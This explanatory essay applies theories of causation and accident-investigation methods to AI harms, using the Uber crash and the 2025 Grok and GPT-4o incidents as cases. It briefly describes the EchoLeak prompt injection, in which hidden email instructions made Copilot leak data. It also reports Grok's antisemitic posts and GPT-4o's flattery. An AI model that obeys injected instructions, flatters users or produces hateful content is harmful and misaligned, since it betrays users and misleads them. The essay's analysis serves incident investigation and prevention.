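# What counts as a root cause when a learned AI system causes harm

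## What it means to call something the cause

A root cause is the cause that an inquiry singles out as fundamental, usually because correcting it should stop the same harm from happening again. A contributing factor is any other condition that made the harm more likely or worse. Engineers, accident investigators and courts have long used such terms for machines built to a written design. These terms are harder to apply to AI systems such as chatbots. A chatbot chooses its words by a rule that it learned from data (a learned policy) rather than one a programmer wrote, and nobody can read through that rule to find the faulty line. The chatbot's answer also depends on things that people wrote or chose, from the operator's instructions to the software that connects the model to its tools.

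### Six layers where a cause may lie

In an invented case, a customer tells an online pharmacy's chatbot that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A dozen messages later she asks what would help her back pain. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin, and she ends up in hospital. The cause may lie in one or more of six layers.

| Layer | What it is | Its possible part in this harm |
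|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the model first learned | Countless web pages recommend ibuprofen for back pain, and few of them mention warfarin |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that shapes how the model answers | Raters preferred short, confident replies to replies full of warnings |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer or operator gives before any user input | The pharmacy told the chatbot always to recommend a product it stocks |
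| Scaffold | The software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and checks | To save money, it passes on only the last ten messages, so the model never saw the word "warfarin" |
| User input | What the user typed | She did not repeat that she takes warfarin |
| Deployment context | Where, and for whom, the system runs | A pharmacy's website, at night, with no pharmacist on duty |

The first two layers work through training, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes in an explainer on why AI systems misbehave. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. If it predicts "the" after "to be or not to", the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "be" more probable. After this stage, the model can continue a text but is poor at refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning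 further adjusts the same numbers using chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. No one stores an instruction such as "recommend ibuprofen" at any of these stages.

The trained policy outputs a probability for every possible next token. As CSET notes, the surrounding system often draws from the more likely tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous answer the next.

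### The but-for test and its repairs

The usual test of causation in law, and the one most people use, counts something as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015) calls this the but-for test in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* and shows where it fails. The test may work well enough in the pharmacy case. If the chatbot would have warned the customer had it seen her early messages, the ten-message limit is a but-for cause. The instruction to recommend a product may be another, since the test allows an event to have many causes.

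The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, two fires merged and destroyed property that either would have destroyed alone. Without one fire, the other would still have destroyed the property, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the loss. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The same problem can arise when a chatbot has been fine-tuned never to talk a customer out of a purchase and its system prompt contains the same instruction. An engineer who deletes the instruction, sees no change and concludes that the prompt was harmless is making the same mistake as someone who concludes that neither fire caused the loss.

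The other classic failure is pre-emption, where one event causes the outcome before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone agrees that her throw broke it.

The legal scholar Richard Wright concluded from such cases that the but-for test can show that something is a cause but not that it isn't. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) develops his replacement, the NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition contributed to an outcome if some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition. In the merged-fires case,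 one such set contains the first fire, oxygen and fuel but not the second fire. Another contains the second fire but not the first, so both fires count as causes. If the second fire had arrived after the house had burned down, its set would have lacked a house to burn, and only the first fire would count.

Wright's most telling example for AI is *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case in which twenty-six mills polluted a creek. Each mill discharged a trivial amount, so none was necessary or sufficient for the stench. Suppose that any fifteen discharges were enough to cause it. Each mill then belongs to a set of fifteen that would not be enough without it, so each contributed. Training data is often more like the creek than the fires, because a model that learned a habit from thousands of web pages would usually still have learned it if any one page had been missing.

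The NESS test also has a weakness, because it relies on generalisations about which conditions are enough to produce a result. *Causation in the Law* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records the objection that dependable generalisations of this kind hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. Illness and human decisions do not follow settled patterns, and neither do answers sampled from a model. The training, the prompt and the question together may make a bad answer probable without guaranteeing it.

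Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different route. An investigator first writes down a causal model, that is, a list of variables and an equation for how each depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, the third, X is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, with those variables frozen at the values they actually had, changing X would have removed the outcome.
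3. X contains nothing superfluous.

In the bottle example, the variable to freeze is "Billy's rock hits", whose actual value was "no". If we hold it at "no" and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Freezing a variable at its actual value never makes the bottle's survival depend on Billy's throw in the same way.

The method also applies to software. Suppose the pharmacy's scaffold keeps stored replies to common questions, and it sent the customer a stored reply recommending ibuprofen without calling the model. Without the stored reply, the model would have answered and also recommended ibuprofen, so the stored reply fails the but-for test. But we know from a log that the model never ran. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the stored reply, the customer gets no bad advice, so the stored reply caused this harm. Deleting it would still not protect the next customer, which is why the actual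 cause of an event can be a poor candidate for its root cause.

Whether something counts as a cause depends heavily on how the investigator models the situation. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. Each is a cause under the two earlier versions of Halpern's definition, but under the 2015 version each is only part of the cause, which is the two together. If the investigator adds variables recording whether the fire was started by lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a full cause under the 2015 version too. Halpern regards this as a merit, and had already written in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that A may cause B in one model and not in another. He also concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and hopes at most to show that a definition is useful.

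Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that nobody should treat a possible cause as pre-empted without independent evidence that it was, and that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition break this rule. For the stored reply, the log provides that evidence. Without it, an investigator who draws the arrows so that the scaffold acted first is assuming what the investigation should establish. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and lists several later refinements, the latest of which extends the theory to mechanisms that involve chance.

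### Why one condition gets the name

All of these tests tend to identify too many causes. Oxygen, for example, is a but-for cause of every house fire. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to call any one of them the cause. People still single out one condition as the cause, which philosophers call causal selection.

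Hart and Honoré thought that people follow principles when they single out one condition as the cause. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) sets out the two main ones, which are that people pick what is abnormal and that they pick free and deliberate human acts. People say that a short circuit caused a fire, and don't mention the oxygen, because oxygen is normally present. If the fire were in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they would call the oxygen the cause. Custom can also determine what counts as normal. People don't expect a general-purpose chatbot's website to have a pharmacist, but they do expect a pharmacy's website to have one, so its absence there may be the first thing an inspector notices.

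*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues that the relevant idea of normality mixes what usually happens with what ought to happen. One experiment it discusses separates the two. A receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though both regularly do. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. Both acts contributed equally to the shortage. People asked whether Professor Smith caused the problem gave an average rating of 5.2 on a scale where 7 means strong agreement, while those asked about the assistant tended to disagree. Hitchcock and Knobe explain that the word "cause" helps people find the factor they should change. In this case, making the professor obey the rule is a better remedy than making the assistant go without a pen.

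Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, reports experiments in which people favour the abnormal factor when both factors were needed for the outcome, but the normal one when either would have been enough. Normality seems to make no difference in pre-emption cases, where one factor produces the outcome before another can. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, people give her throw the top causal rating and his zero, however often either of them throws rocks. Woodward finds that several purposes could explain these patterns, including choosing the best intervention and assigning responsibility, and that people sometimes select a cause that serves their own purpose badly. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that most writers since Mill have expected only a pragmatic account of how people select causes, and proposes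 a principled one based on a trade-off between abstract and stable explanations.

For practical inquiries, though, the purpose clearly matters. An engineer who must make the pharmacy's chatbot safe by morning will focus on the ten-message limit, because changing it takes a minute. A researcher may care more about why the model recommends medicines without first asking what else the customer takes, and will look to fine-tuning for the cause. A court has to decide whose conduct fell short, and could name the decision to run the service with no pharmacist. All three can agree on every fact and still name different root causes. But whatever the purpose of the inquiry, a layer that did not contribute to the harm cannot be its root cause.

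### Two changes and one jump in harm

Choosing one cause is even harder when two changes have little effect separately but a large effect together. In a similar case, CSET attributes GPT models' odd fixation on goblins in April 2026 to the compounding effects of two post-training processes. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a newly fine-tuned model with a new system prompt and counts harmful answers per 10,000 conversations. It finds 1 with neither change, 2 with the new fine-tune alone, 3 with the new prompt alone, and 40 with both.

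Undoing only the fine-tune reduces the harms from 40 to 3, preventing 92.5% of them. Undoing only the prompt change reduces them to 2, preventing 95%. These shares add up to 187.5% because most of the harms needed both changes, so each of those harms is counted twice. Either team can therefore truthfully report that the other team's change was responsible for more than 90% of the harms.

A manager who wants shares that add up to 100% can use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing what several players earn together. Each change's share is the rise in harms it brings, averaged over every order in which the changes could have been made. The fine-tune adds 1 harm if it comes first (from 1 to 2) and 37 if it comes second (from 3 to 40), an average of 19. The prompt adds 2 if it comes first and 38 if it comes second, an average of 20. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 39.

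This division is tidy, but nobody discovered it in the chatbot. The fine-tune alone adds 1 harm and the prompt alone adds 2, which leaves 36 that occur only when both are present. Shapley's rule splits those 36 equally. Other rules split them differently and also reach 39:

| Rule for the 36 joint harms | Fine-tune | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally (Shapley) | 19 | 20 |
| Divide in proportion to the separate effects | 13 | 26 |
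| Charge to the later change, if that was the prompt | 1 | 38 |
| Charge to the later change, if that was the fine-tune | 37 | 2 |

An experiment can establish only the four rates, and even those take many conversations to measure. Distinguishing a rate of 2 in 10,000 from a rate of 3 in 10,000 by two standard errors takes about 200,000 conversations under each condition. Treating each of the six layers as a two-position switch gives 64 combinations to test.

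### One harm or a rate of harm

Halpern separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about what caused one person's cancer. The customer in hospital wants the second kind of claim, about what caused the answer she received. A good experiment can show that, with the new fine-tune in place, the new prompt raises harms from 2 to 40 per 10,000 conversations, but it cannot identify which of the 40 harmed customers would also have been harmed under the old prompt.

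It can support a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did in fact occur. If p1 is the rate of harm with the factor and p0 the rate without it, then under certain assumptions

probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) / p1.

For the prompt with the new fine-tune, this gives (40 − 2) / 40, or 0.95. For the same prompt with the old model, it gives (3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The formula gives more than one half whenever a factor more than doubles the risk, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as a criterion of legal responsibility.

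The formula assumes that there is no confounding, which means that nothing else differs between the conversations with the factor and those without it. If the company used the new prompt only at night, when sicker people write in, the formula would count harm from their illness as an effect of the prompt. Randomly assigning prompts prevents this. The formula also assumes that the factor never prevents a harm, which random assignment doesn't ensure. If a prompt raises the rate of harm from 30 to 40, the formula gives 0.25. But the prompt might have prevented all 30 harms that would have occurred without it and caused 40 new ones, in which case it was necessary for every harm that occurred. Without the second assumption, the true value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

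Chance inside the model causes a further difficulty. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study mechanisms that remain random even after every hidden influence is fixed. For such a mechanism, the condition that a factor "never prevents a harm" requires harm to be either certain with the factor or impossible without it in every situation. A chatbot that draws its words at random will seldom meet that condition. Watson and Beckers replace it with a milder one, that the factor does not make harm *less probable* in any situation. Under the milder condition, (p1 − p0) / p1 is in general only a lower bound.

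If there are no hidden influences, the probability of necessity is 1 − p0, where p0 is the probability of harm without the factor. This is because removing the factor means drawing the outcome again, and the new draw is harmless with probability 1 − p0. For the prompt that raised harms from 2 to 40 in 10,000, the probability of necessity is 0.9998. A prompt that raised them from 2 to only 2.1 would get the same value, because when harm is rare, almost any second draw is harmless.

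An investigator who has the full record of the customer's conversation can replace the average rates with rates for that conversation by running the model on it many times with each prompt. If 60 runs in 100 recommend ibuprofen with the new prompt and 30 in 100 with the old, the familiar formula gives 0.5 and 1 − p0 gives 0.7. More runs would make the two rates more precise, but the two answers would still differ because they rest on different views of what "the same conversation without the prompt" means when the words come from a random draw. A finding about a single harm should therefore state both rates, not only the probability calculated from them.

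## The 2018 Uber crash and the methods of accident investigation

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained sensor data, video of the road and of the operator, and phone records. Few harms involving an AI system are as well documented, yet people still disagree about what caused this one.

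### Six seconds on North Mill Avenue

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software labeled unknown objects "other".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
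| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

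Two design rules turned these changing labels into bad predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, and gave unknown objects no goal. The software also discarded the record of an object's movement whenever the label changed. As a result, each time it relabeled the woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object and could not use her earlier movement to predict her path.

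The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because its design included no such goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept the same label for her long enough.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Vasquez, the operator, got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

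The delay probably mattered less than the four seconds of bad predictions before it. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had braked at once, within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it would have slowed only to between 31 and 35 mph before impact.

The Volvo also had emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, reached a similar result on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy.

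Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such use. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

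### The NTSB and the prosecutors

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that rarely fails
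- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The NTSB attributed the three failings at Uber to a poor safety culture. Visual Expert, a human-factors commentary, objects that the NTSB did not list the driving system among the contributing factors. The NTSB did criticise the system's design in its findings, but treated it as a risk that Uber should have managed.

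Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, but not Uber. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She advised the police to get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

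The NTSB and the prosecutors reached different conclusions largely because they were answering different questions. The NTSB exists to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame, so it can call a weak safety culture a contributing factor without deciding who was guilty of it. A prosecutor needs a defendant whose own conduct and state of mind meet the definition of a crime. Dozens of decisions by managers and engineers may make a test programme dangerous even if none of them is a crime. Vasquez's conduct was much easier to prosecute because she was one person with one task, and a camera had filmed her neglecting it. Her conduct was also the kind of deliberate human act that, according to Hart and Honoré, people tend to single out as the cause.

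The safety driver's plea to endangerment did not establish that she caused Herzberg's death. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death, while endangerment requires only that she recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. No civil court ruled on Uber's responsibility either, because the company settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Fortune (2018) noted that the settlement avoided a possible precedent on liability. The NTSB's findings would have been of limited use in a civil trial, because federal law bars the agency's reports from evidence in suits for damages.

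The NTSB made six recommendations, addressed to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber. They call for safety plans, outside review of those plans and a proper safety management system. The probable cause the NTSB named is not a root cause in the usual sense, because the NTSB expected to prevent a recurrence mainly by correcting things other than that cause.

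### Five whys

The simplest method of root cause analysis comes from Toyota's factories. An investigator asks why the accident happened, then asks the reason for that answer, and continues for about five rounds. For the Uber crash, this method produces two chains of answers, depending on who or what should have braked.

| Round | Why did the operator not brake? | Why did the software not brake? |
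|---|---|---|
| 1 | She was looking at a phone | It predicted the collision too late to prevent it |
| 2 | Supervising a car that rarely failed had made her complacent | It kept predicting that Herzberg would stay still or follow the next lane |
| 3 | Uber had removed the second operator and seldom checked the videos | Each new label erased the record of her movement |
| 4 | Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan | The label kept changing, for reasons nobody has published |
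| 5 | Arizona did not require one for tests with an operator on board | |

An investigator who stops after one round of the left-hand chain will recommend dismissing the operator. After three rounds, the investigator will recommend a second operator and regular video checks, and after five, a change in state rules. The right-hand chain leads to a software repair in the third round, then to a question that the investigator can't answer from the NTSB's evidence. The method has no rule for choosing a chain or deciding when to stop. Because each answer has to be a single cause, neither chain shows that both failures were necessary for the crash.

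### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason separated active failures, which people at the scene commit, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create long before. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the Uber crash, including HFACS, a classification scheme that builds on Reason's model. HFACS has four levels, and an analyst can fill them in from the NTSB's findings:

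1. *Organisational influences.* Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and gave the job to a head of operations with no experience of safety management.
2. *Unsafe supervision.* Uber cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the preceding year, but there is no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos.
3. *Preconditions for unsafe acts.* Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. It was dark, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking.
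4. *Unsafe acts.* She looked at a phone instead of the road.

This analysis reaches the company much sooner than the five whys do, and it leads to a different kind of recommendation, which is to add slices or close holes. Uber had done both by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking, and had installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. The analysis stops at the last slice the investigator draws. HFACS in this form ends with the organisation, so it leaves out Arizona's rules unless someone adds a fifth level.

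Some of the failures in this crash helped to cause others, whereas the Swiss cheese model suggests that failures line up by bad luck. Uber's engineers could hold back the brakes because they relied on an attentive operator, but the car's good record made the operator less attentive.

### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, sets out her model for such interactions, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *Engineering a Safer World*. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst draws a hierarchy of controllers, each of which has to keep the level below it within safe limits. Each controller acts on that level, receives feedback and relies on a process model of the current situation. The process model may be a manager's belief or a set of variables in a program.

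Slides by Thomas (2018) list four ways control can become unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one too early or too late, or apply one for too short or too long a time. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP after an accident. The investigator identifies the hazard and the safety limit, draws the control structure, examines why each controller acted as it did, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommends changes. In the Uber crash, the hazard is a test car on a collision path with a person, and the safety limit is that something must stop the car in time.

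| Controller | Unsafe control | Flaw in its picture or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Required no safety plan for tests with an operator on board | Received no application or statement from Uber |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's braking | Seldom looked at the videos that would have shown operators' inattention |
| Driving software | Gave no braking command in time | Lost Herzberg's movement at each change of label |
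| Operator | Steered too late and braked after impact | Was not watching, and got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |

CAST leads the investigator to recommend repairs to the links between controllers. In this case, the software should alert the operator when it detects an emergency, and managers should get regular reports on how attentive their operators are. The investigator also has to explain why each decision seemed sensible at the time. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, did something similar in a concurring statement, where he applied the phrase "automation complacency" both to Vasquez and to Uber's decision to drop the second person when testing was going well.

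CAST has no built-in stopping point either. An analyst could add the federal regulator, Uber's investors or the competitors it was racing. The result is a long, unranked list of flaws. Leveson intends this because she thinks searching for one root cause leads investigators to miss the others.

### The case against a single root cause

The physician Richard Cook makes the argument most concisely in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Complex systems have many defences, so an accident needs several faults at once. Each fault is necessary but none is sufficient alone, so it is wrong to call any one of them the root cause. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, adds that investigators construct a cause rather than find it, because the evidence doesn't determine where they should stop. The three analyses of the Uber crash support him, since they use the same NTSB findings but each ends at a cause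 that depends on its method.

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) named this problem "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" after studying eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual assumes a model of how accidents happen, which leads investigators towards certain causes and remedies. Stanton similarly notes that investigators using methods based on early models tend to look for faulty components and emphasise human error. A later study of the Uber crash shows that newer methods can have the same weakness. In *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, Appicharla (2025) combines the Swiss cheese model with other methods and adds cognitive biases to the list of things to look for, and most of the lessons he then draws from the crash are cognitive biases.

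Health care has long experience with root cause analysis because many hospitals have to use it after serious incidents. *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) objects to the name because it implies a single cause when there are usually several. The paper also found that investigations often produce weak remedies, such as reminders and more training, and that hospitals examine incidents one by one and so miss patterns across them. These problems are partly the result of hurried and underfunded investigations, which a better theory of causation would not fix.

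Investigators can reply that they still have to choose among causes. In Stanton's summary, Rasmussen's risk management framework, on which STAMP draws, implies that preventing a collision from happening again requires a remedy for every cause. No company or state can remedy everything at once, and a list without priorities lets each reader pick whichever cause is cheapest to fix. Congress also requires the NTSB to determine probable causes, so the agency cannot decline to name one.

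Investigators do need to set priorities, but they should rank remedies rather than causes. An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, and the Volvo's own automatic braking prevented it in most of Volvo's simulations. The two remedies look about equally good for this crash, but braking looks better over many trips, because the NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Working automatic braking should therefore rank above another reminder to watch the road, even though the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

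### From test drivers to AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, bring this tradition to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and code editors. They take HFACS as one model and likewise treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Their framework has three categories:

- *System factors* come from development and stay the same from one use to the next. They are training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
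- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use. They are the definition of the task, the tools and the information that the agent receives.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible breakdowns in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

The first two categories largely match the six layers in the pharmacy example. The third, cognitive errors, corresponds to the "unsafe act" in HFACS. Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigation that ends at "the agent misunderstood the request" is as incomplete as a crash investigation that ends at driver error. Ezell and colleagues stress that the category describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

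They test the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The scaffold failed to filter the malicious text (a system factor), and Copilot had access to an inbox that strangers could write to (a contextual factor). The cognitive error is unclear from public information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway, and an engineer would fix these two problems differently.

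To settle such questions, Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep three sets of records and to share them with investigators on request:

- *Activity logs:* every input and output of the model and of each part of the scaffold, including prompts, web pages, the chain of thought, actions and timestamps.
- *System records:* documentation of training, a change log for each version, and the exact version and settings, so that investigators can run the same system again.
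- *Tool records:* what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, which permissions and credentials it had, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after use.

Incident reports could contain redacted logs, since full logs hold private data. It is harder to ensure that the logs still exist when an investigation begins. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. They propose keeping full logs for an initial period, which would be extended if an investigation begins and would be longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions. Some laws now require reports of serious incidents, but a report written after the logs are deleted can contain little more than a description of the harm.

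Even in a complete log, a model's chain of thought may not reflect the process that produced its answer, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, so it is weaker evidence than the video of Vasquez looking down. The framework also produces hypotheses that still need testing. If a log shows that an agent read a malicious web page and then leaked a password, the page is a likely cause, but investigators would have to run the agent again without the page to learn how much difference it made.

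### What a learned component changes

Nearly every technical fault that the NTSB explained in the Uber crash was something a person had written or decided. Engineers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. They had also made it discard an object's movement history whenever the object's label changed, delayed its braking, and switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. They could find each of these decisions in the design, reverse it and test the result, and Uber later reversed all four.

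The NTSB says at one point that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. But by the NTSB's own description, this omission concerned the goals that the software assigned to pedestrians after recognising them. It explains why the software might have mispredicted a pedestrian's path, but not why it failed to recognise one. Appicharla, who attributes the failure to a deep neural network, points out that the NTSB did not investigate the machine-learning algorithms behind the changing labels or say whether the training data had gaps.

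If a neural network produced the labels, there may be no missing or broken requirement or faulty line of code behind them. Suppose Uber had required its software to recognise 99% of pedestrians in a large set of test scenes. A network could pass that test and still fail on a woman pushing a bicycle at night, even if everyone involved had followed the rules. The individual labels are also hard to call defects. "Bicycle" was partly right, and it did harm mainly because hand-written rules erased the record of her movement and assumed that bicycles follow their lanes.

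The NTSB observed that recognising objects is hard for any automated driving system, and concluded that developers should expect recognition failures and add other layers of protection. This is sound advice for preventing deaths, and developers can follow it without knowing why the network failed. But it does not help them predict what else the network will fail to recognise. Such predictions matter more when the learned component chooses actions as well as labels, as it does in an AI agent.

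Uber checked whether its new software would have avoided the crash. In a simulation, a version from September 2018 labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. But the new version differed from the old in several ways, so no one could tell from the simulation which change made the difference. To explain why the old software labelled Herzberg as it did, engineers would have had to run it on the recorded sensor data while altering one thing at a time, such as the bicycle or the lighting, or retrain it with more examples of people pushing bicycles. The NTSB had a playback of the sensor data, but its report describes no such experiment.

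## Grok and GPT-4o in 2025: finding the cause by undoing a change

When software suddenly starts failing, engineers usually undo the latest change. If the fault disappears, they treat that change as the cause. Two AI companies explained failures of their chatbots this way in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI traced antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok to old instructions that an update had added to the prompt. OpenAI traced a burst of flattery from ChatGPT to changes in the training of GPT-4o. Both companies could run their systems again without the suspected cause, an experiment that the NTSB's report on the Uber crash does not include.

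### xAI's account of the Grok posts

Grok replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI disabled Grok's replies that afternoon and published an explanation three days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

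According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added a set of abandoned instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. The fault therefore began in the scaffold, which assembled the wrong system prompt. xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying language model.

To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, which means that it removed parts of the prompt to see what changed. It blamed three lines:

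- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to reinforce any hatred already present in a thread. It deleted the added instructions and then simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone.

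The cause of an incident two months earlier had been much easier to find. IT-Online reported that on 14 May someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answers about baseball. Anyone who read that instruction could guess its effect. The instructions added in July mention neither Jews nor Hitler, so connecting them to the posts required an experiment. xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, but the public copy did not include the July instructions.

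### What deleting a line can show

In a prompt ablation, an engineer can rerun a recorded conversation many times with and without a single line of the prompt. If the rate of hateful replies falls from 30% to 20% without the line, the engineer needs about 150 runs with each prompt for the difference to reach two standard errors. The evidence is stronger if the hateful replies return when the engineer puts the line back. It also helps to replace the line with a harmless one of similar length, because almost any edit to a prompt can shift a model's answers.

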